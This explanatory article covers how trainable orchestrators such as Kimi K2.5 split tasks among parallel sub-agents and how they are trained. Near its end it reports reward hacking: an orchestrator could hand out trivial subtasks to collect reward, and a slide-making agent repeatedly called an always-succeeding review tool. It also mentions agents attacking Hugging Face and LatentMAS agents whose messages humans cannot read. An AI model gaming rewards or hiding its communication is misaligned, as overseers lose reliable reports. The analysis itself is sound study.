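# Trainable orchestrators for parallel AI agents: dispatch, reward, credit and oversight

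## What a trainable orchestrator is

A trainable orchestrator is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to split a task into parts, assign them to other AI agents that work in parallel, and combine their results. The best documented example is Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026 by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Most of what follows covers how such a model learns to delegate, how to tell whether the training helped, and what happens when hundreds of agents act at once.

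### One task, done twice

One demonstration in Moonshot AI's post *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* is a request for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes text that may include a call to a tool such as a web search, software runs the call and gives the model the result, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. Given this request, a single agent would choose 100 niches, search the first, open a few pages, note three names and go on to the second.

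Searching the niches one at a time is slow, since the agent reaches the hundredth only after finishing the other ninety-nine. A less obvious problem is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every page the agent has opened takes up room there. When the window fills, as Moonshot AI describes it, the system folds up or summarises the older history to make space. The summary loses detail, and later reasoning gets worse. This matters because the agent must finish with one table covering all 100 niches, including the ones it searched hours ago.

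As an orchestrator, Kimi K2.5 first researches and defines the niches, then creates 100 sub-agents, one for each niche. Each sub-agent has its own context and tools, and sends back its conclusions without its browsing history. The orchestrator then assembles the table from these conclusions, so no single context window has to hold the whole search.

Moonshot AI claims that K2.5's swarm completes broad searches up to 4.5 times faster than a lone agent. The company advertised K2.5 with 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, an average of 15 calls each. If the sub-agents shared the calls evenly and worked in parallel, they would finish searching in about the time of 15 calls, nearly a hundred times faster than a lone agent making all 1,500 in sequence. The claimed speedup is smaller partly because the orchestrator has to define the parts before any sub-agent can start, wait for the slowest one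 to finish, and then merge the results. The 4.5 figure doesn't come from the YouTube task, but the same delays apply there.

The YouTube run is a demonstration rather than an experiment, because Moonshot AI's post does not compare it with a single-agent run of the same task or report how many of the 300 names were right. The size of the swarm is also uncertain. A later Moonshot AI help page, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, lists 300 sub-agents for the run in the text and 100 in the caption below.

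Three terms recur from here on. The orchestrator is the agent that splits the task, starts sub-agents, assigns them work and combines their results. A sub-agent is an agent that the orchestrator starts for one subtask. These are roles, and the same underlying model can fill both. An agent swarm is any large group of agents working at once on one task, with or without an orchestrator. (Moonshot AI's product is called Agent Swarm, with capitals, and it does have an orchestrator.)

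### Four ways of dividing the work

Many systems run several agents at once, and the label "multi-agent" covers nearly all of them. They differ in who or what decides how to divide the work.

In a hand-written workflow, a programmer makes that decision in advance. Moonshot AI traces its product to one such workflow. In June 2025 a member of its team wanted Kimi to gather stock-market information every day. She wrote a Python script that checked the news for broad economic trends, looked up past counts of stocks that had risen by the daily limit, dug deeper if certain conditions held, and combined the findings. She stopped at line 100 and said, "I'm hand-coding a multi-agent system." A script like hers is predictable and easy to read, but it is useless for a request about YouTube creators, because each new kind of request needs new branches.

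A model prompted to delegate divides the work itself while the task is running, guided by written advice from its developers. Anthropic described such a system in a June 2025 engineering post about its Research feature. A lead agent plans the search and starts sub-agents that work in parallel. Its prompt contains rules of thumb for how many to start, such as one for a simple fact and more than ten for a complicated question. Early versions started dozens of sub-agents for trivial queries, and the engineers responded mainly by writing better prompts.

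An orchestrator trained to delegate has its rule for delegating in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the K2.5 orchestrator learned to direct up to 100 sub-agents without preset roles or a hand-written workflow. The sub-agents' weights stayed frozen during training. The reward depended on the quality of the final answer and, for part of the training, also on whether the orchestrator started sub-agents and whether they finished their subtasks. Nobody wrote down when the model should start three sub-agents and when a hundred, so a supervisor cannot look the rule up in code or a prompt and has to infer it from what the orchestrator does.

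Peers can also organise themselves without an orchestrator. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, they formed teams and divided up the work without being prompted to. Training may still have played a part. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has explained in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging each other.

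One can classify a system by what an engineer would have to change to alter its division of labour. For the stock-market script, the engineer would change the code. For Anthropic's Research feature, they would mainly change the prompt, and for K2.5 they would change the weights through more training. With self-organising peers, there may be no single thing to change, because the division emerges from the messages that many agents send.

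Real systems mix these, since a trained orchestrator still works within limits that programmers set. When Moonshot AI tested K2.5's swarm mode on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, it allowed the orchestrator at most 15 steps and each sub-agent at most 100. The company calls the swarm "self-directed", which is fair within those limits.

### The reinforcement learning involved

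Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it try things and scoring the results. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the short pieces of text it writes one at a time. An order to start a sub-agent is also a string of tokens, so training can make such orders more or less likely without a separate mechanism for delegation.

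A rollout is one complete attempt at a training task, from the prompt to the final reward. An orchestrator's rollout includes its orders to the sub-agents, the results they return and the final answer. The reward is a number that scores the attempt. In the simplest scheme it is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

On its own a reward is hard to interpret. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Training methods therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than the average it is compared with. One widely used way to get that average is to run the same prompt several times and compare the attempts with one another. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this in 2024 under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization. If r_i is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

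A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

Take four rollouts of one search question, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1.

- The mean is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.
- The differences from the mean are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squares to 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5.
- Dividing each difference by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1.

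(Some software divides by n − 1 when it computes the variance. The advantages then come out at about ±0.87, and the signs stay the same.)

The update makes the tokens of the first and fourth rollouts more probable and those of the second and third less probable. Each rollout moves the policy's weights in the direction A_i × ∇ log π(rollout i), where π(rollout i) is the probability the policy gives to the tokens it wrote in that rollout, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. Practical versions also limit how much one update can change the policy.

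Suppose that in the first and fourth rollouts the orchestrator started twenty sub-agents, while in the second and third it searched alone and ran out of context. The update shifts the policy towards delegating on similar questions. If the solo attempts had succeeded and the others had failed, the same calculation would have shifted it towards working alone. Because the formula doesn't favour parallel work in itself, designers who want the orchestrator to try it have to provide an incentive through the reward or the choice of tasks.

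The size of the advantage depends on how rare success is. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the single success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a lucky success on a hard task has a strong effect on the policy. If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the group provides no training signal, so the useful tasks are those the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The standard deviation is also zero when all the rewards are equal, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

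This formula represents a family of methods and may not be Moonshot AI's exact method. The K2.5 announcement describes the reward in some detail but does not give the rule that turns rewards into updates.

### The credit-assignment problem

Credit assignment means working out which agent or decision deserves credit or blame for a result. The advantage above does very little of this, because it attaches one number to a whole rollout. Suppose a successful attempt used twenty sub-agents, of which one found the answer, sixteen found nothing and three returned errors that the orchestrator happened to ignore. The advantage is +1, and the update makes all twenty assignments more likely, including the useless ones. If the sub-agents were learning too, the three that were wrong would get the same credit as the one that was right. Moonshot AI addresses this by freezing the sub-agents. On its help page,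 it compares the system to a football team in which only the coach learns, so that all credit and responsibility "clearly belong to the orchestrator's scheduling decisions." That claim is too strong, because freezing settles which agent should change but not which of the orchestrator's many decisions made the difference. The orchestrator also still takes the blame when a frozen sub-agent botches a sound assignment.

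### From hand-built systems to Kimi K3

In 2025, multi-agent systems relied heavily on human design. The stock-market script and Anthropic's Research feature both date from the middle of that year. Judging by a slide reproduced in Understanding AI, OpenAI still presented multi-agent AI at its 2025 developer conference as a matter of fixed architecture and formal hierarchy. Brown complained in June 2025 that the field's methods needed too much human guidance and would not scale. He had a stake in the complaint because he was working on an alternative, but Moonshot AI's team drew much the same lesson from its hundred lines of Python.

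Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, with swarm mode as a research preview. It said a swarm could use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. Kimi K2.6 followed on 20 April, with stated limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 "coordinated steps" (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2.6*).

These figures are best read as orders of magnitude. For K2.5, the announcement gives "up to" 1,500 tool calls, while the product post gives "over" 1,500. For K2.6, the announcement counts steps and the help pages count tool calls, and a step need not contain exactly one call. On these rough figures, K2.6 enlarged the swarm without giving each sub-agent more to do, since 4,000 steps or calls across 300 sub-agents is about 13 each, compared with 15 before. The advertised speed-up did not change either. The help pages give 4.5 times for a swarm of 300, the same factor Moonshot AI had claimed for 100, with no separate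 measurement for the larger swarm.

All of these are a company's statements about its own product. Outside sources repeat them, but this adds little evidence. For example, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware and its economics, lists the K2.6 figures in a timeline that it credits to Moonshot's channels. The timeline also lists another model, K2.7-Code, announced on 12 June.

Kimi K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, came out on 17 July, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). By August it had replaced the earlier model in the swarm product. Moonshot AI's help page from that month, *Agent Swarm*, lists K3 as the model behind the service, under the label "K3 Swarm", and still gives the limit as 300 sub-agents.

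Moonshot AI unveiled K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It is K3 with much more training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the gains to reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once. The limit of 300 sub-agents predates K3.1 Pro and may not apply to it. The rival company MiniMax was still using K3.1 as the comparison for its own new model in early December, according to The Standard's *MiniMax jumps fourfold on 'most intelligent model', M4 debut*.

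## How the orchestrator divides and dispatches work

An orchestrator has to decide when to start sub-agents, which sub-agent gets each piece of work, what to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Zhang (2026) lists these five decisions in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of 84 papers, benchmarks and industrial systems available by 4 May 2026. A system can make one of these decisions well and another badly, so it helps to know what a bad choice looks like for each.

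The orchestration trace shows how an orchestrator divides and dispatches work. It records which agent started which, along with their instructions, actions, messages and results. Zhang defines it as a graph of events, which can be decisions by the orchestrator, sub-agent starts, tool calls, messages, returned summaries or merges of results. Each event is labeled with the agent, its role and the content, and arrows connect it to the events it depended on. The trace branches where the orchestrator starts sub-agents and joins where it merges their results, whereas a lone agent's trace is a straight line.

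An ordinary log lacks those arrows. When fifty sub-agents write to one log, neighbouring lines are usually unrelated, so someone who finds a wrong name in the finished table of YouTube creators can't quickly trace it to its source. With the arrows, they can trace it to the sub-agent that supplied it, then to the page that sub-agent read and the instruction it received.

### When to start sub-agents

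At any point an orchestrator can do the next piece of work itself, start one or more sub-agents, or wait for those already running. At each stage, K2.5 either calls a tool or starts a group of sub-agents. Other designs do not let the orchestrator do the work itself. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu et al., 2026), the orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, also bars the orchestrator from using tools and hides part of the task from it, to test how well it delegates rather than what it knows.

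Starting several sub-agents makes sense when the parts of a task don't depend on one another's results and each part is big enough to justify explaining it to a sub-agent. The 100 YouTube niches meet both conditions. A quick lookup is too small, and a calculation in which every step uses the previous result can't run in parallel.

Moonshot AI's technical report on K2.5 names two opposite failures. In serial collapse, the orchestrator falls back on one agent although it could use many. The trace shows a single sequence of steps, even though the task has clearly separate parts. In spurious parallelism, the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The trace then shows branches that repeat each other's searches, or whose results never reach the final answer.

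Traces between these extremes are harder to judge. If the orchestrator starts five sub-agents and gets the right answer, the trace doesn't show whether it would have done just as well alone. Zhang points out that, without further assumptions, training runs can show this only if the orchestrator makes the other choice from a comparable point in some of them.

### A proof as a dependency graph

Subtasks can run in parallel if none depends on another's result. A dependency graph shows these dependencies, with an arrow from each subtask to the subtasks that use its result. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) includes one for a project that ran from February to June 2026. Agents translated a theorem of quantum physics into Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step of a proof. The theorem gives the conditions under which two sets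 of matrices describe the same family of quantum states. The orchestrator was a general-purpose model, often Claude Opus, that worked from a written prompt and was not trained for the job.

The table below simplifies the central part of their graph and leaves out some groundwork at the bottom. The second column matters more here than the mathematical names.

| Subtask | Must wait for | Earliest round |
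|---|---|---|
| Quantum Perron–Frobenius theory | – | 1 |
| Wielandt bound | – | 1 |
| Single-block theorem | – | 1 |
| Canonical-form reduction | Perron–Frobenius theory, Wielandt bound | 2 |
| Symmetry construction | Single-block theorem | 2 |
| Block separation | Canonical-form reduction | 3 |
| Basis of normal tensors | Block separation | 4 |
| Multi-block theorem | Basis of normal tensors, single-block theorem | 5 |

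Suppose every subtask takes one round. A lone agent needs eight rounds. A team needs five, because the subtasks from Perron–Frobenius theory to the multi-block theorem form a chain of five, and no number of helpers can shorten it. The speed-up is 8/5, or 1.6. (Moonshot AI's critical steps measure the same kind of limit in a K2.5 run.)

Two sub-agents are enough to reach that limit, so a third would save no time. They take Perron–Frobenius theory and the Wielandt bound in round one, canonical-form reduction and the single-block theorem in round two, and block separation and the symmetry construction in round three. The last two subtasks then run one after the other.

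A finer division allows more parallel work. The core proof contains about 2,300 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) in 233 files, and agents can often prove lemmas within one row of the table in parallel. But each extra piece needs its own instructions and adds to the merging.

Some of the waiting is also avoidable. A proof often needs only the statement of an earlier result, so an orchestrator can settle the statement, let the dependent work start and have the proof filled in later. Lean's standard library lacked Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so Lu and colleagues' project assumed it as an axiom for the first weeks and proved it afterwards.

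This saves time only if the statement is the right one. In an early round, the agents assumed that the matrices could satisfy two normalisation conditions at once, which most matrices cannot. Their proof was valid, but it covered a much smaller class of cases than the physicists intended, and the agents later had to reorganise many earlier arguments. According to Lu and colleagues, errors take the most work to correct when an unintended assumption enters early and later lemmas build on it.

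An orchestrator also rarely has the whole task graph at the start. The one in *E³-Orch* (2026) sets milestones, plans a graph of dependent subtasks, delegates them, and plans again based on the results.

### Two agents and one file

Logically independent subtasks can still conflict, because a dependency graph records which results depend on each other but not which files the sub-agents edit. For example, the graph has no arrow between Perron–Frobenius theory and the Wielandt bound, but the sub-agents working on them may both need a new lemma about the same operator. If both open the file that defines the operator, each may save a version without the other's changes.

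When two sub-agents share a file, the orchestrator can let one edit it while the other only reads it. If both need the same lemma straight away, it is better to make the lemma a separate subtask and have both wait for it. The orchestrator can also give each sub-agent its own copy of the file, but the copies must then be merged.

Lu and colleagues report that conflicting edits took a lot of work to reconcile, so their orchestrator mostly avoided them by dividing the files. It sorted the remaining work into groups of files that did not overlap, launched three to five sub-agents at a time, merged their changes and compiled the whole project. The separation was a convention that the software did not enforce. A sub-agent could also change a definition in its own file while another was still building on the old version. Compiling everything at the end catches this if the change breaks a proof.

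The orchestrator's prompt, reproduced in the supplement, includes the sentence "Parallelize independent lemmas by delegating them simultaneously," so the paper is not quite right to say that this way of working was neither enforced nor hinted at. The orchestrator may well have arrived at the number of sub-agents and the use of separate files by itself, since the prompt mentions neither. Even that is uncertain, because agents were instructed to consult a set of pinned notes at the start of each session, and by the end of the project these notes covered orchestration policy.

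### Whom to give what

An orchestrator starts a sub-agent with a dispatch call. In AOrchestra, a dispatch call has four parts. The instruction states the goal and what counts as success. The context holds the information the sub-agent should work from, the tools limit what it can do, and the model is the language model that runs it. A call for the Wielandt bound might look like this, with details borrowed from Lu and colleagues' set-up:

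| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Prove the bound in Lean with no unfinished steps, and assume no more than the source paper does. Edit only the two files listed. |
| Context | A memo from an earlier sub-agent on which library lemmas apply, and a list of tempting statements known to be false, with counterexamples |
| Tools | File editing, the Lean compiler's error reports and a search of Lean's library, but no web search |
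| Model | An expensive one, because later proofs will rest on this result |

None of the four parts is specifically for files, so here the instruction has to settle who may edit what.

Gao and colleagues build a similar call into a formal definition of a swarm. For a task x, a swarm is

S(x) = (o, H, Π_o, Π_h, U, B)

where o is the orchestrator, H is the set of available sub-agent configurations, Π_o and Π_h are the policies of the orchestrator and the sub-agents, U contains the tools and outside environments, and B is the budget, which may limit steps, agents, time or money. At each step t, the orchestrator sees the current state s_t and draws an action from Π_o. When the action is to start sub-agent i, the orchestrator also sets its configuration

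φ_i = (r_i, m_i, τ_i, c_i)

which consists of a role r_i, a model m_i, tools τ_i chosen from U, and a local context or subtask prompt c_i.

The orchestrator creates the sub-agents during the run, so S(x) does not list them. The available configurations, the tools and the budget are fixed in advance. If H_t is the set of sub-agents running at step t, the parallelism at that step is ρ_t = |H_t|. Gao and colleagues speak of swarm behaviour when ρ_t exceeds 1 at some step and the task benefits from the division. Their definition requires an orchestrator, so it is narrower than the everyday sense of "swarm" and would exclude the self-organising agents that attacked Hugging Face.

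The role can come from a fixed list or be created for each subtask. Lu and colleagues used six fixed roles, including a proof writer, a library scout and a reviewer, and the human supervisor added a role whenever the same bottleneck recurred. Ruan and colleagues object that a fixed list takes a lot of engineering and can't cover every subtask an open-ended system will meet. Both approaches are reasonable for their settings, because Lu and colleagues' agents spent months on one kind of work, whereas a general assistant may be asked about YouTube creators and taxes on the same day.

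The choice of model depends on how serious a mistake would be. Lu and colleagues gave proofs to expensive models, because a wrong attempt is hard to detect and can affect later tasks, and gave library searches to cheaper ones, because a failed search is easy to repeat. According to Zhang, ParaManager puts sub-agents and tools in a single list, so the orchestrator can also call a tool directly when delegating to a sub-agent isn't worth the overhead.

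One sign of bad assignment is that the orchestrator sends nearly everything to whichever sub-agent is slightly better than the rest. Zhang calls this one-dominant-agent collapse and found no general remedy in the surveyed work. A more ordinary sign is a sub-agent reporting that it has no way to open the page it was supposed to read, which is a fault in the dispatch call.

### What to communicate

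A sub-agent receives only the task information that the orchestrator passes on. In Lu and colleagues' system, it has no access to the orchestrator's conversation and works from its instructions, notes and files. This keeps the details of other agents' work out of the sub-agent's context, and keeps far more detail out of the orchestrator's.

If 100 sub-agents each make 15 tool calls, and each call returns 2,000 tokens, the sub-agents take in 30,000 tokens each, or 3 million in total. If each sub-agent then returns a 200-token summary, the orchestrator receives 20,000 tokens. Moonshot AI trained K2.5 on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens. The full tool output would fill that length more than eleven times, while the summaries take up less than a tenth of it.

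When the orchestrator's context fills up on a long project, the software in Lu and colleagues' system condenses the older exchanges but keeps the list of running sub-agents and open tasks, so that the orchestrator doesn't launch the same work twice. The large context also makes orchestrator calls expensive. They averaged about $40 each in the project's records, compared with $8 for the proof writer.

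The orchestrator still has to choose how much context to pass on. Ruan and colleagues warn that sharing too much adds noise and sharing too little omits something critical. In the YouTube task, if the orchestrator asks for the "top three creators" without saying whether that means by subscribers or by views, some sub-agents will use one measure and some the other. Each row of the table will look fine, but the rows won't be comparable. Passing on the full conversation would probably prevent this, but all 100 sub-agents would have to read it when one sentence defining "top" would be enough.

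On a long project, the orchestrator also needs to pass on what earlier sub-agents learned. Before a hard proof, Lu and colleagues' orchestrator sent a scout that used little compute to search Lean's library. The scout wrote a memo with the exact theorem statements, and the orchestrator attached it to the proof writer's context. Without such notes, each new sub-agent would have had to rediscover the same dead ends.

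Repeated searches and answers that can't be compared suggest that the orchestrator gave its agents too little information. The opposite fault is sending more and more messages that have no effect. Zhang links this to training schemes that score individual messages, because sending more messages then earns more reward. The survey also describes LatentMAS, in which agents exchange internal numerical representations instead of text. It reportedly achieves a 14.6% gain without training, but a person reading the trace could not see what the agents told each other.

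### How to combine the results

How the orchestrator should combine results depends on how the pieces relate. For separate rows of a table, it needs to do little more than collect them and check for duplicates. If several sub-agents answered the same question, it can take a vote or compare their evidence. For code or formal proofs, it can merge the files and run the tests, which is the most reliable method because it doesn't depend on the sub-agents' reports of their own work.

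For most other material, the orchestrator reads summaries and writes a new one. Zhang calls this "lossy and uncalibrated". It is uncalibrated because the orchestrator has no measure of how far to trust each claim. Suppose three sub-agents look up a company's founding date. Two find copies of the same mistaken article, and the third finds the company's registration. A vote gives the wrong date, and if the summaries contain only dates, the orchestrator has no basis for overriding the vote. Zhang found no method in the pool that models the uncertainty of sub-agents' claims.

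Summaries can also leave out conditions, as the normalisation error in the physics project shows. A report that the theorem compiled without errors would have been true but would have omitted that the proof covered only a narrow class of cases. Human reviewers found the problem by reading the blueprint, a 150-page plain-language account of the proof linked to the Lean code.

A better summary can include the conditions and the sources, but it will still omit information whose importance the sub-agent had no way of knowing. For example, the sub-agent for niche 12 may open a page that also ranks the creators in niche 47. It has no reason to mention this, and the sub-agent for niche 47 never sees the page. A single agent doing both searches might have noticed the ranking.

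Existing systems limit the information lost in summaries by keeping more than the summary. An AOrchestra sub-agent returns relevant files and references with its summary, and error logs if it failed. Lu and colleagues' system stores the full reports from finished sub-agents, and the orchestrator can retrieve them even after the software has condensed the orchestrator's context. Both arrangements help only if the orchestrator suspects that something is missing.

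Contradictions left in the final answer are the clearest sign that the orchestrator combined results badly. Zhang also describes aggregation leakage, where the orchestrator copies returned text word for word into its own record and so seems to make progress without learning anything new. Combining may well be the hardest of these skills for current models, since it scored consistently below splitting and delegating in SwarmBench's ratings of the orchestration process.

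### When to stop

An orchestrator usually stops when it receives an outside signal or reaches a fixed limit. Lu and colleagues' automatic review used both, repeating rounds of comments and repairs until no comments remained or the fifth round ended. An outside signal works well when something can check the answer, as the Lean compiler does for a proof. Fixed limits, such as the 15 orchestrator steps Moonshot AI allowed on BrowseComp, control cost but apply whether or not the next step would have helped.

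A better rule would weigh the expected gain from another step against the resources it uses. Suppose the current answer has a 70% chance of being right, another step would raise that to 75%, and the designers decide that a gain of 2 percentage points is enough to justify a step. The orchestrator should take that step. If the next one would add only 1 point, it should probably stop.

However, looking only one step ahead can make an orchestrator stop too early. A search may add nothing until a second sub-agent checks what it found, while the two together may add 10 points against a penalty of 4. An orchestrator that judges each call separately would stop before the search. Runs that end too early tend to leave blank cells or unchecked claims, while runs that go on too long end with several calls that don't change the answer.

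Zhang found no method in the May 2026 pool that explicitly trained the stopping decision by reinforcement learning. Such a method would make stopping an explicit choice and train it against the resources that continuing would use. Trained orchestrators can still learn something about stopping, because a reward for correct answers also influences when they answer.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (July 2026) adds a small controller that can end a run early. After each operation, the controller predicts whether keeping the current result would be better than finishing the planned run, considering both accuracy and delay. It learns from recorded runs after the orchestrator's training is over, so the orchestrator itself does not learn to stop.

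Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, published in November, do train the orchestrator to do it. At each step their orchestrator either calls a worker (their word for a sub-agent or tool) or chooses "stop". A call to worker j has a cost c_j, and stopping ends the run and brings the task reward R, a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of

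R − λ × (sum of the costs c_j of all calls made)

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. The workers stay fixed. This is almost exactly what Zhang had said was missing, a stop action trained against a cost-adjusted return. Because the return includes everything that happens later in the run, the orchestrator can in principle learn that a search is worth making for the sake of the check that follows.

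Liu and Xiong's orchestrator calls its workers one at a time, so it always has the last result when it decides what to do next. The orchestrator of a parallel swarm may have results from eighty sub-agents while twenty are still running, and it must choose whether to wait for them or answer without them. Liu and Xiong's method does not train that choice.

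## Training the orchestrator while the sub-agents stay fixed

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to delegate using Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on frozen checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. Moonshot AI's technical report on K2.5, the main source for PARL, explains the design but omits several settings needed to repeat the training.

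### Sub-agents as part of the environment

In Moonshot AI's tests, and presumably in training too, the orchestrator delegates with two tools. The `create_subagent` tool takes a name and a system prompt that sets the sub-agent's role and limits. The `assign_task` tool takes that name and a description of the job. When the sub-agent finishes, the orchestrator gets back a single message.

PARL treats this message as an observation, like the text a web search returns. The orchestrator reacts to it, but the update excludes the tokens the sub-agent wrote. If the orchestrator takes three steps and ten sub-agents take 30 steps each, the run has 303 steps, and training adjusts the orchestrator's behaviour in only three of them. *E³-Orch* uses the same arrangement with a different reward.

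One of Moonshot AI's two reasons for freezing the sub-agents is ambiguous credit. The final reward doesn't show which sub-agents did their jobs, and freezing them removes the need to work that out. Their mistakes still add noise to the orchestrator's reward, but this noise tends to average out over many rollouts.

The other reason for freezing the sub-agents is to avoid unstable training. Moonshot AI doesn't explain this in detail, but a hypothetical example shows the difficulty. An orchestrator sends sub-agents to find companies' founding dates, and they are right 80% of the time if it tells them to check the official register and 50% of the time if it doesn't. If the sub-agents are frozen, that difference stays the same, and the orchestrator gradually learns to mention the register. If they were learning too, they might start checking the register anyway, or start skimming long instructions.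 The orchestrator would then be learning from results that no longer reflect how its sub-agents behave.

Because the sub-agents stay fixed, they never learn to work for this orchestrator. A sub-agent that buries its findings in background material will still do so at the end of training. The orchestrator can ask for shorter answers, but it can do little if the sub-agent ignores the request. The orchestrator may also learn to avoid assigning jobs that its sub-agents do badly, which makes sense during training but becomes a handicap if someone later swaps in better sub-agents. Methods that also train the sub-agents can avoid these problems, but they have to deal with ambiguous credit and instability.

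Some complaints about the finished product may be related to freezing the sub-agents. According to *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?* (2026), a review on Hugging Face, people who used the swarm to fill in spreadsheets found that every sub-agent defined the columns slightly differently. Sub-agents trained for this kind of teamwork might have learned to state the definition they used. But the orchestrator could also have prevented the problem by including the definitions in its instructions, so these complaints don't show that freezing caused it.

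### A reward with three parts

For a task x and a rollout y, the PARL reward is

r_PARL(x, y) = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it when they complete their subtasks. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much the two extra rewards count, and both fall to zero during training.

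Moonshot AI added r_parallel to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to work alone instead of delegating. Before training, the model is already a capable single agent but has little practice at delegating. Its first attempts may give sub-agents vague or overlapping jobs, and these attempts score worse than working alone. The update then makes delegation rarer, so the orchestrator has fewer rollouts from which to learn to delegate well. Moonshot AI calls this a local optimum, meaning that any small change from working alone lowers the score, even though a larger change would raise it.

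Agents can show a similar reluctance to delegate without any training. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a supervising system repeatedly redesigned a team of agents that was speeding up a piece of GPU code. One version let the agent start a partner, but it never did. In the next version, the supervisor started two agents itself, and the score rose from 0.34 to 0.49. One of the two reached a dead end and the other made all the gains, so this is weak evidence that working in parallel helped.

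Hard tasks add another problem, because a group of rollouts with equal rewards gives no training signal. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, gives the probability of such a group. If each of G rollouts succeeds with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, the probability that all the rewards are equal is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each rollout has a 5% chance of success, all eight rollouts in a group will fail about 66% of the time. With r_perf alone, the rollouts in such a group all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The extra terms in PARL can make their rewards differ.

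For example, suppose there are four rollouts of one task, with λ1 = 0.2 and λ2 = 0.1. Let r_parallel be 1 if the orchestrator starts any sub-agents and 0 otherwise, and let r_finish be the share of sub-agents that complete their subtasks. These weights and definitions are assumptions, because Moonshot AI has published neither. In the first rollout, the orchestrator starts ten sub-agents, eight finish, and the answer is wrong. In the other three, it works alone and also gets the answer wrong.

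With r_perf alone, all four rewards are 0, so the update doesn't change the orchestrator. With the extra terms, the first rollout's reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the other three stay at 0. The mean is 0.07, which puts the first rollout 0.21 above it and the others 0.07 below. The update therefore makes delegation more likely, even though delegating hasn't yet produced a right answer.

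Now suppose one of the three solo attempts succeeds and earns 1, which raises the mean to 0.32. The successful attempt is now 0.68 above the mean, the delegating attempt is 0.04 below and the two solo failures are 0.32 below. The update therefore mainly reinforces the solo attempt that worked. With weights of this size, r_parallel gets the orchestrator to try delegation without outweighing the reward for a correct answer.

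Moonshot AI has not published a run without r_parallel, so its effect on K2.5 is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), in which ParaManager's orchestrator received a reward for using varied tools. Without that reward, learning levelled off early and at a lower score. The reward targeted tool variety rather than parallel work, but both rewards are meant to make the policy explore instead of settling too soon on a familiar routine.

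### Spurious parallelism and how r_finish can fail

Rewarding the orchestrator for starting sub-agents can encourage spurious parallelism, where it starts sub-agents without giving them workable assignments. Moonshot AI discourages this with r_finish, which rewards the orchestrator when sub-agents complete their assignments. Few sub-agents will complete an unworkable assignment, so the orchestrator loses that part of the reward.

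This works only if finishing a subtask indicates useful work. An orchestrator could hand out trivial subtasks, such as looking up today's date, and do the real search itself, so every sub-agent would finish without doing useful work. The table compares four ways of reaching the same correct answer, with the same assumed weights and definitions as before.

| What the orchestrator does | r_finish | Reward early in training | Reward once λ1 and λ2 are zero |
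|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Starts ten sub-agents with no workable assignment; none finish | 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Divides the task into ten real parts; eight finish | 0.8 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Hands out ten trivial subtasks; all finish | 1 | 1.30 | 1 |

Early in training, r_finish correctly rewards the real division more than the empty assignments, but it rewards the trivial subtasks most. It can also discourage useful delegation, because difficult subtasks are less likely to be finished than easy ones.

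Moonshot AI doesn't report whether K2.5's orchestrator ever did this. A single agent being trained to make slide presentations in *Learning to Present* (2026) did something close to it. The agent received a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step, and one of its tools reviewed the slides without changing them and always reported success. The agent came to call that tool over and over instead of making slides. Its average reward still rose from about −1 towards 0, so the training curve looked like progress. Both the bonus and the lack of a penalty for moving away from the original model contributed to the failure.

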